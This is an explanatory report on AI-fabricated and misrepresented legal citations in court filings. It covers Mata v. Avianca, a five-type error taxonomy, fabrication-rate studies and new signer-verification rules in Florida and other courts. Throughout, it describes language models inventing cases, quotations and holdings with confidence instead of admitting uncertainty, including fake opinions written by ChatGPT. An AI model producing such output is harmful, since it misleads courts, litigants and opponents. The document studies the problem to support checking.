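# Who must check AI-drafted material in court, tribunal and agency decisions

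## How AI errors travel from a draft to a binding decision

Courts, tribunals and government agencies decide disputes largely on paper. Each side submits filings that set out its arguments. In common-law countries such as the United States, Britain and India, those arguments rely on earlier court decisions and statutes, which the filings cite. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, lawyers, people without lawyers, judges and officials have used generative AI to draft legal documents. The software sometimes cites cases that no court decided, and a few of those cases have ended up in rulings.

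A fabricated citation is a reference to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist. Many lawyers and researchers call it a hallucination. A misrepresented authority is a real case or law cited for a point it does not support. It is usually harder to spot because a quick search will confirm that the case or law exists.

### Mata v. Avianca

The problem became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in the federal court in Manhattan. The airline asked the court to dismiss the claim, and the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such decisions, the lawyers said their limited research subscription gave them poor access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist and included invented quotations. When the airline's lawyers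 and the court questioned the cases, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted what looked like copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

On June 22, 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to each judge falsely named on an invented opinion. He found bad faith based on what he called "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court", most of which came after the first questions. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that appeal courts now quote to lawyers his statement that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

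Six weeks before *Mata*, an appeal court in Western Australia found that an unrepresented litigant (a party without a lawyer) had cited fictitious authorities, and it suspected ChatGPT. But *Mata*, the Manhattan case, had all the features that later cases would repeat. The drafter lacked good access to a legal database, and the opponent checked the authorities after the signer had failed to.

### Why a language model invents cases

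A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which text is likely to come next. Case citations have a rigid form, so a model trained on many thousands of them can produce a plausible pair of names, a volume number and a court for a decision that does not exist. The model does not look the case up unless it has a search tool and uses it.

To explain why a model invents a case instead of admitting uncertainty, Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, draws on an argument by Kalai and colleagues about how developers train and grade models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting uncertainty earns none. Training under such scoring therefore favors confident answers. In a legal document, however, a wrong case is worse than a blank, because it can mislead a court,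 while a blank only means someone must do an extra search.

A model is also more likely to fabricate when it was trained on little text about a subject. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reviews the evidence from academic writing, where early studies found that invented references often combined real authors' names with fictitious titles. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked the answers of several older models, including GPT-4o and o3, and found that 66.9% of the precedents they cited were false, compared with 14.8% of the statutes. A plausible reason is that thousands of documents quote a well-known article of a civil code, while most individual decisions appear in very few.

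### Five kinds of faulty citation

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton University study, sorts the errors that courts have described into five types. An example of a correct citation is *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The names identify the parties, and "997 F.2d 762" means that the decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 in a printed series of federal decisions. The number 767 is the pinpoint citation, the exact page that supports the writer's statement. The parentheses give the court and the year.

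The most obvious error is citing a case that does not exist. In *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, an unrepresented plaintiff in Nevada federal court cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which is not a real decision.

A mismatched case name pairs one case's name with another's reference number. The plaintiff's lawyer in *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive* cited a case called *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* with a number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. Anyone who looks up the number finds a real decision, so a hurried checker who does not compare the names may accept the citation.

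A wrong pinpoint is a citation to the right case but the wrong page. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a citation they altered themselves, from page 514 to page 511. Their court example involves a missing pinpoint rather than a wrong one. In *SASC v. School Supply Connection*, an Ohio federal court warned a lawyer who had supplied no page numbers that it would disregard such citations. A reader with no page number, or a false one, may have to go through the whole opinion to check whether it supports the point.

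A misquotation attributes false wording to a real decision. In *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive*, a party quoted the Supreme Court's decision in *Chambers v. NASCO* on courts' "inherent power to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct". The phrase sounds like the Supreme Court, but it does not appear in *Chambers*.

Misrepresenting a holding, which is what a court actually decided, does the most damage to an argument. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a defendant's lawyer wrote that a Pennsylvania appeal court had required plaintiffs in *Blackwell v. Eskin* to show a statement's precise defamatory content and its origin. *Blackwell* is a real decision, but it contains nothing about identifying the defamatory words in a complaint.

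Each type of error takes a different amount of work to catch. A non-existent case can be found in a minute or so by looking up the reference, and a mismatch by comparing the names. Catching a misquotation requires the full text, and catching a misrepresented holding requires reading and understanding the case. Hicks adds a problem that is not on the Princeton list, a real case that a later court has overturned. Detecting it takes a citator, a service that tracks what later courts did to each decision. Software can do some of this work, but its results are very uneven across the five types.

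### From the drafter to the appeal court

Between the first draft and a final ruling, several people have a chance to stop a bad citation.

Errors can enter with the drafter, who may not realize that AI is involved. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary case in a High Court dispute. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, according to the passage quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Two senior judges called the prosecutor's explanation of how the case came to be relied on "unsatisfactory".

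The draft next goes to the signer, the lawyer or party who takes responsibility for the filing by signing it. Signers are best placed to check the draft because they chose the arguments and can ask the drafter where a case came from. Liu and colleagues document lawyers who failed to check and told courts that they lacked time. Unrepresented litigants normally draft and sign their own filings, which removes one check. They also lack subscriptions to the commercial databases and often do not know that AI can invent a case.

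If the signer misses the error, the job of catching it passes to people who did not cause it. The opponent has a strong motive to look, and in *Mata* the airline's lawyers did. But an opponent may have no lawyer either, or may find it easier to answer the argument than to investigate its sources. The filing then goes to court staff, mainly the law clerks who read filings and research points for a judge, and finally to the judge, who has to decide whether to rely on it. Courts have repeatedly described opponents, clerks and judges as badly placed to do this checking.

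A court can also suspect a problem but not resolve it. In January 2026, a Kansas federal court issued a warning in *Mendez v. City of Topeka* without establishing whether the plaintiff's brief contained any invented material. Charlotin later ran the brief through his own checking software, which identified at least two fabrications and several misrepresentations.

AI errors can skip most of this chain in two ways. In many American courts, a party's lawyer writes a proposed order, a draft ruling for the judge to sign, so an invented case can get into a ruling without anyone redrafting the text. Judges also use AI themselves, and no opponent gets to answer a judge's draft before it becomes the decision. One of Charlotin's January 2026 entries, from the High Court of Andhra Pradesh in India, lists four fabricated cases and records a judge as the user of the AI tool.

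Bad citations also reach the appeal court, the last stage, directly through the parties' appeal briefs. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy appeal in the Seventh Circuit, one of the regional US appeal courts, in which a creditor's brief contained many erroneous and even invented citations. The majority reminded the lawyer to take care. Judge Hamilton, dissenting, wanted a sanction because the errors "made this court's work more difficult than it should have been".

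### What changes when a ruling binds

Before the judge rules, a bad citation is fairly easy to remove. The signer can withdraw or correct the filing, or the judge can ignore the citation. Afterward the parties must obey the ruling, even if it relies on the bad citation. The ruling may end a claim or order someone to pay, and it stays in force until a court vacates (cancels) it. Courts generally do that only when a party asks, often within a short deadline, and a party who never learns that a citation was false has no reason to ask. If the ruling comes from a court whose decisions bind lower courts, later judges may follow it without reading the sources it cited.

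Publication spreads the error further, as happened in *Mata*. Judge Castel attached one of the invented opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his own decision, with a watermark warning against citing it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, both imported the full text of the fake case and added hyperlinks to the citations inside it, which led to more fake cases. Within a few days, both had replaced the text with an image.

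Both publishers now place a notice above decisions that discuss suspected fabrications, and both aim to leave the suspect citations unlinked. This seems to have worked for *Varghese*, which only one other court had cited by June 2026, in a decision disciplining a lawyer. But the publishers' task is easier when the court itself has identified the citation as false. If a judge unknowingly relies on an invented case, the decision gives the publisher's editors no such warning.

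### How many cases there are

Most figures on the scale of the problem come from a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started in April 2025 because he could find little data on the subject. It held 979 cases in late January 2026 and 1,455 in mid-May. Demir cites an October 2026 count of 2,203 matters, including 1,264 from 2026. In 933 of those matters, or about 42%, a party had cited a real authority for something it does not support. Robert (2026) reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the total had reached 2,334 by November 23.

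The number of new cases has started to fall, however. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. The last figure covers only a little over half a quarter, and cases discovered later will probably raise the recent counts, but the drop looks too large to be due only to late discovery. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. He also told Robert that he does not think there are that many cases, all things considered.

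At the start of June 2026 the database had 1,058 American cases, of which UNC Law Library attributes roughly 60% to unrepresented litigants and 40% to lawyers. In the same week Lexis had put its warning on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797, so the total depends considerably on who is counting. Britain's numbers are much smaller. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases at the end of October.

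None of these counts measures how often fabricated citations occur. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, and if it discussed AI more than in passing. The counts therefore omit errors that nobody noticed, that the signer quietly corrected, or that the judge noticed but ignored. Coverage is best for the United States, where court information is easier to get. The database also lacks a total for AI-assisted filings, so it can't be used to calculate what share of them contain an error.

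The counts may also include some errors that AI did not cause. Of the 50 most recent entries in late January 2026, 42 listed the AI tool as "implied", and only two named a product. Inferring AI use is usually reasonable because fabricated citations were rare before language models, but Liu and colleagues mention one from 2009.

Invented references have been measured more fully in scientific publishing than in legal filings. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, rather than relying on complaints, and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 alone. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. The proportion missed may well be lower in legal filings, because an opponent has a reason to check them, but we cannot tell from a list that includes only the cases that were caught.

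### How often models fabricate citations

In laboratory tests, researchers give a model a legal task and check every citation it produces. Early results were poor. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues in which general chatbots gave false answers to between 58% and 88% of questions about federal cases.

Specialist legal tools did better. They use retrieval, which means the software searches a legal database and then writes an answer from what it finds. Magesh and colleagues tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, and reported in 2025 that they still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Stanford HAI, the university institute behind the study, called this a substantial improvement on general-purpose models such as GPT-4. These figures count faulty answers, including those that misdescribe a real source, so they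 are not rates of invented citations. The products have also changed since they were tested.

The Princeton experiment is closer to what happens before a filing. Liu and colleagues gave eight ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents, modeled on filings that had got people into trouble. They checked the more than 8,000 resulting citations in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free archive of American decisions, and counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference number did not match. The GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of citations, compared with 1.23% for GPT-4o from mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 from late 2025. The increase from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 was statistically significant.

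Even a fabrication rate of a few percent per citation can make an error likely in a brief with many citations. If errors were independent, a document with 20 citations would have about a 22% chance of containing at least one fabrication at the GPT-4o rate, and about a 74% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. The newer models also put more citations into each document. GPT-3.5 mostly cited famous cases, while the later models cited more obscure ones, which take longer to verify. These figures are lower bounds on the total error, because the experiment did not count misquotations or misrepresented holdings.

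The eight models date from 2023 to 2025, and each was the default in the free version of ChatGPT at the time. Liu and colleagues concluded that the problem would not correct itself as models improve. Newer evidence suggests otherwise, at least for outright invention. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on questions of Thai law and checked every section they cited against the statute book. Without a search tool, the best models almost never invented a citation, but 14.9% of GLM 5.3 Flash's citations were invented. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models invented none or almost none. The models that still invented sections rarely or never used the tool, and their rates reached 23.8%.

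These results were for statutes, and the Japanese results suggest that case law is harder, so the near-zero rates may not carry over to an American brief. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) showed that reported fabrication rates also depend heavily on how complete the checking database is, since a real case missing from it looks just like an invented one. *NitiBench+* deals with this by leaving out citations that cannot be identified as real or invented using its collection of statutes.

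Misrepresented authority has been harder to eliminate. Demir took 1,670 passages from American opinions, removed the correct description of the cited case, and offered each model a set of wrong descriptions plus the option "none of these". Six text-generating models picked a wrong description in 38% to 86% of the passages. Five of the six were current models, though mostly small, cheap ones on low reasoning settings, and the old GPT-4o-mini scored worst. Stronger models presumably do better, but research by the legal AI company Harvey, summarized by Hicks, found that even the strongest sometimes rely on decisions that a court has set aside, or concede points that their client did not need to give up. The cases cited in those briefs are real, so looking them up would not reveal the mistake.

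## The duty of the person who signs a filing

The person who signs a filing is responsible for everything in it, regardless of who or what wrote the draft. This duty is much older than generative AI. Since *Mata*, lawyers and judges have argued about whether the duty already covers invented citations well enough or whether courts should state explicitly that it applies to them.

### Rule 11 in the US federal courts

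Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the signer's duty in the federal trial courts, and Judge Castel relied on it to fine the lawyers in *Mata*. At least one lawyer, or the litigant if unrepresented, must sign every pleading, written motion and other paper. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless the lawyer or litigant promptly corrects the omission.

By presenting a paper to the court, the signer certifies four things: the paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay; its legal arguments are "warranted by existing law" or by a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law; its factual claims have, or probably will have, supporting evidence; and its denials of the other side's facts have a reasonable basis. Barksdale (2026) lists these in *Rules Suggestion 26-CV-21*, which proposes adding a fifth. None of the four mentions citations, but citing a fabricated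 case normally breaches the second, because an invented decision is not existing law.

The certification covers only what the signer knows and believes after making "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so the signer does not guarantee that any of this is true. Courts generally judge the inquiry by what a reasonable person would have done, so a lawyer who sincerely thought ChatGPT was a search engine can still fail that test. The committee that drafts the rule wrote in 1983 that the circumstances include how much time the signer had and whether the signer depended on another lawyer. Neither factor does much to excuse citing an invented case, because looking up a case takes about a minute. They matter more when a filing misrepresents a real decision, because a reasonable inquiry then means reading the decision.

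Either the opponent or the judge can raise a violation. The opponent must write a separate motion describing the conduct, send it to the signer, and wait 21 days before filing it. If the signer withdraws or corrects the paper in that time, the opponent cannot file the motion. Lawyers call this the safe harbor. The judge can order the signer to "show cause", meaning to explain why the paper does not violate the rule. The judge does not have to wait 21 days, but must still give the signer notice and a chance to respond.

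The safe harbor does not apply when judges act on their own, so the drafting committee wrote in 1993 that they should reserve such orders for conduct "akin to a contempt of court". The federal appeal court that covers New York takes this to require bad faith, so Judge Castel had to find bad faith in *Mata* before imposing sanctions. A judge acting without a motion can order a fine payable to the court, but Rule 11 allows an award of the opponent's legal fees only if the opponent filed a motion.

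Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, argues that Rule 11's sanctions procedure does too little to deter fake citations. He would clarify what counts as a reasonable inquiry into AI output, drop the bad-faith requirement when judges act on their own, remove the safe harbor for hallucinations and give judges more power to compensate opponents. He finds that many federal judges have treated even unintentional reliance on fake cases as a clear violation, although some have declined to impose a sanction. These judges have been stricter than Jessica Gunder, an earlier critic, predicted in 2024. She expected courts to punish invented cases under Rule 11 only if the signer lied knowingly or deliberately ignored obvious facts.

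The safe harbor lets a careless signer escape the opponent's motion by withdrawing the paper, which weakens the incentive to check beforehand. But it also gives the signer a strong reason to remove a false citation quickly, before the judge can rely on it.

### Competence, candor and supervision

American lawyers also answer to the authorities that license them. Most states model their conduct rules on those of the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organization.

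The duty of competence in Model Rule 1.1 requires the skill, thoroughness and preparation that the work needs. Under a comment to the rule, lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. A lawyer who cites a case in a filing without reading it will usually breach the duty, even if they didn't know that AI could invent cases.

The duty of candor, in Rule 3.3, is narrower. It forbids a lawyer from *knowingly* making a false statement of law to a court, and it requires the lawyer to correct an important false statement made earlier. A lawyer who believes an invented case is real might not breach the first requirement on the day of filing. Once the lawyer learns that the case is false, staying silent or defending it violates the duty. The *Mata* lawyers harmed themselves mostly by what they did at this later stage.

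Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the lawyers and other staff they supervise follow the conduct rules. Rule 5.3 also covers outside contractors. In Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, the ABA applied these duties to generative AI and advised lawyers to review AI output, including citations, and correct any errors before giving it to a court.

California may go further than the ABA's general wording. In March 2026, at the California Supreme Court's request, a State Bar committee proposed changes to six conduct rules. A new comment on competence would require lawyers to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment" regarding any AI output they use in representing a client (LawSites, *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output*, 2026). The other changes concern client communication, confidentiality, candor,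 and the supervision of lawyers and other staff.

The proposed candor change matters most for citations. It refers to an "obligation to verify the accuracy and existence of cited authorities", as quoted in Pfefferkorn's *Comment to the California State Bar on AI-related proposed ethics rule changes* (2026). Failing to check would arguably be a candor problem whatever the lawyer believed about the cited case. Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) reported that the committee approved revisions on June 12, including broader competence requirements. The second comment period closed on August 6, and according to Demir, California had not adopted the changes by October.

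A state bar can suspend or disbar a lawyer, which a judge cannot do under Rule 11. But disciplinary proceedings usually run separately from the lawsuit, and they don't remove a false citation from it.

### When someone else made the mistake

The person who signs a filing often did not write the draft. Sookman (2026), a Canadian technology lawyer, says a common theme in reported decisions is that busy lawyers rely on juniors or outside freelancers and don't check their work.

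Under Rule 11, the signer is responsible for such errors, and usually the signer's firm is too. The court can sanction any lawyer, law firm or party that violated the rule or is responsible for the violation, and only exceptional circumstances excuse a firm from sharing responsibility for violations by its partners and employees. This wording might cover a freelance lawyer who drafts a brief but doesn't sign it, but it doesn't cover a contractor who isn't a lawyer or the company that made the software. The court cannot fine a client for its lawyer's bad legal arguments.

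In the Wyoming case *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a lawyer used the firm's own AI tool to add case law to a motion, and Rodriguez counts eight non-existent cases in it. Two colleagues had let their signatures go on the motion without reading it. One of them was local counsel, a locally admitted lawyer who joins an outside team. The judge fined the drafter $3,000 and the other two $1,000 each. The drafter's fine was larger because the drafter caused the error, but trusting the drafter did not excuse the other signers.

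Responsibility is harder to divide when a draft passes between firms. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer at one firm used several AI tools to write an outline and sent it to colleagues at a second firm, who put the material into a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. Rodriguez records nine false, inaccurate or misleading citations and quotations. The court-appointed special master, a private lawyer handling disputes over evidence in the case, made the firms pay but did not penalize the individual lawyers. That seems sensible, since each firm could have caught the errors and neither had assigned anyone to check for them.

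A signer who relied on someone else can still avoid a sanction. In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), Donald Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen gave his own lawyer three cases he had found with Google Bard, an AI chatbot. The cases did not exist, but the lawyer thought they came from another attorney and filed them unchecked. Judge Jesse Furman criticized the lawyer's carelessness but imposed no sanction because he found no bad faith. Judges in the Manhattan federal court that decided both *Cohen* and *Mata* must find bad faith when they act on their own. Like the *Mata* lawyers, Cohen's lawyer had failed to check the cases, but Judge Furman did not find that he had tried to mislead the court.

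Blaming the research tool has worked less well. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California lawyer wrote his own briefs and then asked ChatGPT to improve them, not realizing that it might add invented quotations. The appeal court fined him $10,000 and held that no filing should contain a citation, whatever its source, that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified". Specialist tools raise the same problem. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, an October 2026 decision from a New York federal court that Demir mentions, the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Because of the Westlaw name, users may assume that an editor has already checked the output.

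Courts in Canada and England both require lawyers to check AI-generated material they rely on. In Ontario's *Ko v. Li* (2025), a lawyer cited non-existent, AI-generated cases in her factum (written argument) and in oral argument. The University of Alberta's *Selected Canadian Legal Decisions and Directives Regarding Generative AI* (2025) reproduces the main passages of Justice Myers's decision. He held that a lawyer must ensure "human review of materials prepared by non-human technology" and must read cases before submitting them as precedents. At the "barest minimum", a lawyer must not submit a case that does not exist or that stands for the opposite of what the lawyer argues. In *Ayinde* (2025), the English High Court applied the duty to check both to lawyers who use AI themselves and to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research.

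Justice Myers described a duty to read the case, which is more concrete than Rule 11's requirement of "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances." Under Rule 11, a signer who had not read the case could argue that a tight deadline or reliance on a trusted colleague made the inquiry reasonable, but a duty to read the case leaves little room for that argument.

### Florida's new promise

On May 28, 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida added a promise about citations to the state's rule on signatures, in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*. The court acted on its own initiative, and all seven justices agreed. The change took effect on June 15, although the court accepted comments until August 11.

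Under the old rule, the signer represented that they had read the document, that to the best of their knowledge there were good grounds for it, and that its purpose was not delay. The amendment adds a fourth representation, that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited." It applies to both lawyers and unrepresented litigants. It doesn't mention AI, so citing a case that a person made up or copied from an unreliable website also makes the representation false.

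A judge can sanction a false representation, either on a party's motion or on the judge's own initiative, after giving the signer notice and a chance to be heard. The rule lists reprimand, contempt, striking the document, dismissing the case, costs and attorneys' fees as possible sanctions, and it allows others. Unlike the federal rule, it has no 21-day safe harbor.

The representation about good grounds is qualified by "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but the placement of the new words leaves the representation about citations without that qualifier. If the rule is read literally, a signer whose citation turns out to be false has violated it even after a careful search. Judges will probably not punish a careful signer, since the rule says only that the court *may* impose sanctions.

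The phrase "accurately cited" is less clear. A citation with the wrong case name or page number plainly fails this requirement. A citation to a real case that does not support the point may also fail it, but the court did not define the phrase, and a lawyer could argue that a citation is accurate if it leads the reader to the right case. Misrepresented authority is common enough that Florida's judges will probably have to decide the question.

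The court explained in a companion order, AOSC26-12, that it acted because several of Florida's judicial circuits had adopted their own orders requiring signers to disclose AI use and certify accuracy. It called these orders reasonable but said they had created a "patchwork" of obligations. Since June 15, Florida's state courts may not impose such disclosure or certification requirements, whether through a local order, a court policy or an individual judge's practices. They may still educate the public about AI, warn people about sanctions for inaccurate filings and regulate how court employees use AI.

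### Proposals in other courts

The Florida order does not bind federal courts, even those in Florida. On May 29, 2026, the day after the state court acted, Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Jacksonville, emailed the federal rules committee to suggest adding nearly the same words to Rule 11. Signers would certify, as a fifth item, that "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited". She wanted to keep judges who see a gap in Rule 11 from issuing more standing orders, which are general instructions for their own courtrooms. Two judges in her district had issued AI orders in the previous two months, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Federal Judge Proposes Rule 11 Amendment to Address Generative AI*.

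Barksdale's version would be weaker than Florida's, despite the similar wording. The federal list opens by referring to knowledge and reasonable inquiry, and those words apply to every item that follows. So a signer who made a reasonable check and still missed a fabrication would not violate the federal rule.

Barnes & Thornburg reported that the suggestion was pending before the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules. It is unclear what the committee did with it in October 2026. The summary of Law360's *6th Circ.'s Sutton Floats Class Action Limits At Judiciary Panel*, which appears to cover that month's meeting, mentions class actions, legal finance and access to immigration court records, but not Rule 11. Even if the committee supports the idea, the rule is unlikely to change soon, because a federal rule amendment usually takes two to three years.

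Texas has proposed the most detailed promise. In *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), the Supreme Court of Texas published a draft under which the signer would promise to have read the filing and checked that it is accurate, including that no citation, quotation or holding is fabricated. On appeal, the promise would also cover citations of the trial record. A comment explains that verification matters whether or not the signer used AI, and that the rule is not meant for disputes about how to interpret a real case. Lawyers often read cases aggressively, and judges will still have to decide whether some bad descriptions of a holding are fabrications or interpretations.

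The Texas draft is also gentler than Florida's rule. It would require judges to presume good faith and keep sanctions proportionate. Before holding someone in contempt, striking a filing or dismissing a case, they would have to try a lesser sanction or explain in writing why one would not be enough. The Supreme Court of Texas expected the rule to take effect on October 1, 2026, but on September 4 its *Rules Advisories* still listed only the preliminary approval. In October, Demir still called the rule a proposal.

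In April 2026, a Connecticut rules committee proposed a requirement to verify citations. Sawicki (2026), in *Conn. Court Rule Would Make Lawyers Verify All AI Citations*, reports that lawyers and unrepresented litigants could face sanctions that end their case. The AI advisory committee of New York's court system recommended a certification similar to Florida's. According to Bloomberg Law's *Pro-AI Policies Embraced by Court Advisory Panel* (2026), the committee preferred a certification "implicit in the act of signing the paper" to a ban on AI or a disclosure requirement.

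The main texts compare as follows.

| Rule | What the signer promises about authorities | Limited to the signer's knowledge after reasonable inquiry? | Covers unrepresented litigants? | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Rule 11 | Legal arguments have support in existing law, or in a nonfrivolous argument for changing it | Yes | Yes | In force |
| Barksdale's addition to Rule 11 | Authorities exist and are accurately cited | Yes | Yes | Suggested in May 2026 |
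| Florida Rule 2.515 | Authorities exist and are accurately cited | No | Yes | In force since June 15, 2026 |
| Texas Rule 13 | Signer has verified that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | No | Yes | Preliminary approval in June 2026 |
| California conduct rules | Lawyer must verify that authorities exist and are accurate | Not in the quoted wording | No | Not adopted by October 2026 |

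### Does an express promise add anything?

Many judges and lawyers think the existing duties are enough. Judge Leonie Brinkema, who sits in the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, said in June 2026 that her division has no plans for standing orders on AI. She warned that lawyers who "ghost cite" cases should expect sanctions anyway, according to the law firm Baker Botts (2026). England's Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, also considers the existing duties sufficient. Even the State Bar of California called its own amendments "clarifying" and said current rules already provide guidance, in a statement quoted in the ABA Journal's *California Bar proposes first AI-specific changes to ethics rules*.

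The best evidence for opponents of a new rule is the long list of sanctions under the old ones. Judge Castel imposed sanctions in *Mata* without a new rule, as did the judges in *Wadsworth* and *Noland*. A lawyer who ignores one duty to check also seems unlikely to obey a second. Most of the signers in these cases understood what the law required, but they trusted a tool or a colleague, or didn't take the time to check.

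However, the existing rules have gaps that a promise about citations would close. Suppose a lawyer cites an invented case for the principle that a judge must assume the facts in a complaint are true when deciding whether to dismiss it. Hundreds of real decisions support that principle, so the lawyer's argument has support in existing law, which is the test under Rule 11, even though the citation is fake. A judge can still find another basis for a sanction, but under Florida's wording the fake citation would clearly be a violation.

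The gap is wider in Texas. Under the current rule, a groundless filing breaches the signer's certification only if it was also made in bad faith or to harass. A careless lawyer who believes a fake case is real has neither motive, so might not breach the certification. The draft would make groundlessness, bad faith and intent to harass separate violations, and would add the duty to verify.

An express promise may also help people who have never read a court rule, if they see it before filing. Someone without legal training can easily understand "the legal authorities identified exist" but will get little from "warranted by existing law."

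There is little evidence on whether such promises reduce the number of fabrications. Since December 2024, Ontario's civil rules have required a factum to include a signed statement that the signer is satisfied every listed authority is authentic. The requirement did not prevent the error in *Ko v. Li*, where a factum filed in 2025 cited non-existent cases and lacked the statement. However, a clerk can spot a missing statement without reading any cases. Florida's promise comes automatically with every signature, so there is no separate statement whose absence a clerk could spot.

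The fall in new cases during 2026 does not settle the question either. Charlotin's quarterly counts cover many countries, and they started falling before most of these changes could have had an effect. A useful test would check every citation in random samples of filings from Florida and a similar state, from before and after June 15. Nobody appears to have done this yet.

An express promise probably adds little to a lawyer's duty in federal court, where judges already punish invented cases. It adds more in a state like Texas, where the current rule depends on motive. Florida's court commentary describes the amendment there as mainly a uniform replacement for varied local orders. Uniformity helps a lawyer who works across the state even if the number of fabrications stays the same.

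### Litigants without lawyers

Unrepresented litigants account for most of the American cases in Charlotin's database, so any rule about signatures has to work for them too. They aren't licensed lawyers, so the professional duties of competence, candor and supervision don't apply to them, and neither would California's proposed rules.

Self-represented litigants without Westlaw or Lexis can still do part of the check for free. They can often find and read a case on CourtListener, which covers many American decisions, or CanLII, which covers Canadian ones. These collections have gaps, so a missing case is not necessarily fake. Without legal training or a citator, it is much harder to work out what a decision held and whether later courts have rejected it. These litigants can therefore vouch fairly easily that a case exists, but they may lack the skill to vouch for its holding.

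The bigger obstacle for unrepresented people is that they may not know a check is necessary. Sookman argues that they don't understand how unreliable language models are, partly because the answers come with authoritative-looking citations. He accepts that courts must protect the integrity of their proceedings, but thinks that applying lawyers' ethical standards to people who have never heard of them creates further problems.

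American courts formally apply the same Rule 11 standard to everyone. The drafting committee wrote in 1983 that judges have enough discretion to account for the special circumstances of people without lawyers. In practice, judges usually use that discretion when setting the penalty. Many give a warning first, as in *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, and respond more severely if the litigant repeats the errors or the errors are extensive.

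Courts can penalize the signer severely. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a Missouri appeals court dismissed an unrepresented man's appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000 toward the other side's legal fees after he filed a brief in which 22 of the 24 cited cases did not exist. He said he had hired an online consultant who claimed to be a California lawyer, and that he had not known the consultant would use AI. Because he had signed the brief, he was responsible for the consultant's work, just as a lawyer would have been.

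Canada's Federal Court also applies the same standard to parties with and without lawyers. In *Okogun v. Canada* (2026), which Sookman quotes, an unrepresented man in an immigration case cited non-existent case law and told the judge that he had used AI. The court held that its obligations to protect the integrity of proceedings "do not depend on whether a party is represented". Alberta's Court of Appeal has similarly said that lawyers and unrepresented litigants "should not expect leniency" when they ignore clear requirements.

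Canadian tribunals, which handle smaller disputes less formally, tend to apply the duty less strictly. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decides small claims and condominium disputes, mostly online. Its rules forbid parties from including non-existent cases or legislation, or false evidence, including AI-created material. In *Blanes v. Stellers Jay Academy* (2026), a party without a lawyer cited two cases that did not exist and misrepresented a well-known Supreme Court of Canada decision. The tribunal disregarded the arguments that rested on them. In *Whitaker*, it relied on an earlier ruling that its duty to give reasons does not require it to answer arguments with no basis in law.

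The province's Workers' Compensation Appeal Tribunal allowed an appeal by an injured worker who had apparently used AI, but warned the worker that AI submissions often contain errors and that "ultimately the party is responsible for the content". The AI material had not affected the outcome. At Ontario's workplace insurance tribunal, a paralegal representing a worker cited two appeal decisions that did not appear to exist. The tribunal refused to consider them and dismissed the appeal. The worker had not drafted the argument and may not have known what was in it.

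Ignoring a fake case is often a proportionate response to an honest mistake. The litigant loses only the argument that had no legal support. But the opponent may already have spent time or money searching for the case, and this approach protects the ruling only if somebody notices that the case is fake, as the tribunals in these examples did. The workers' compensation decision-maker wrote that AI submissions are "relatively easily identified" by an experienced reader, but that claim is based only on the submissions the reader caught.

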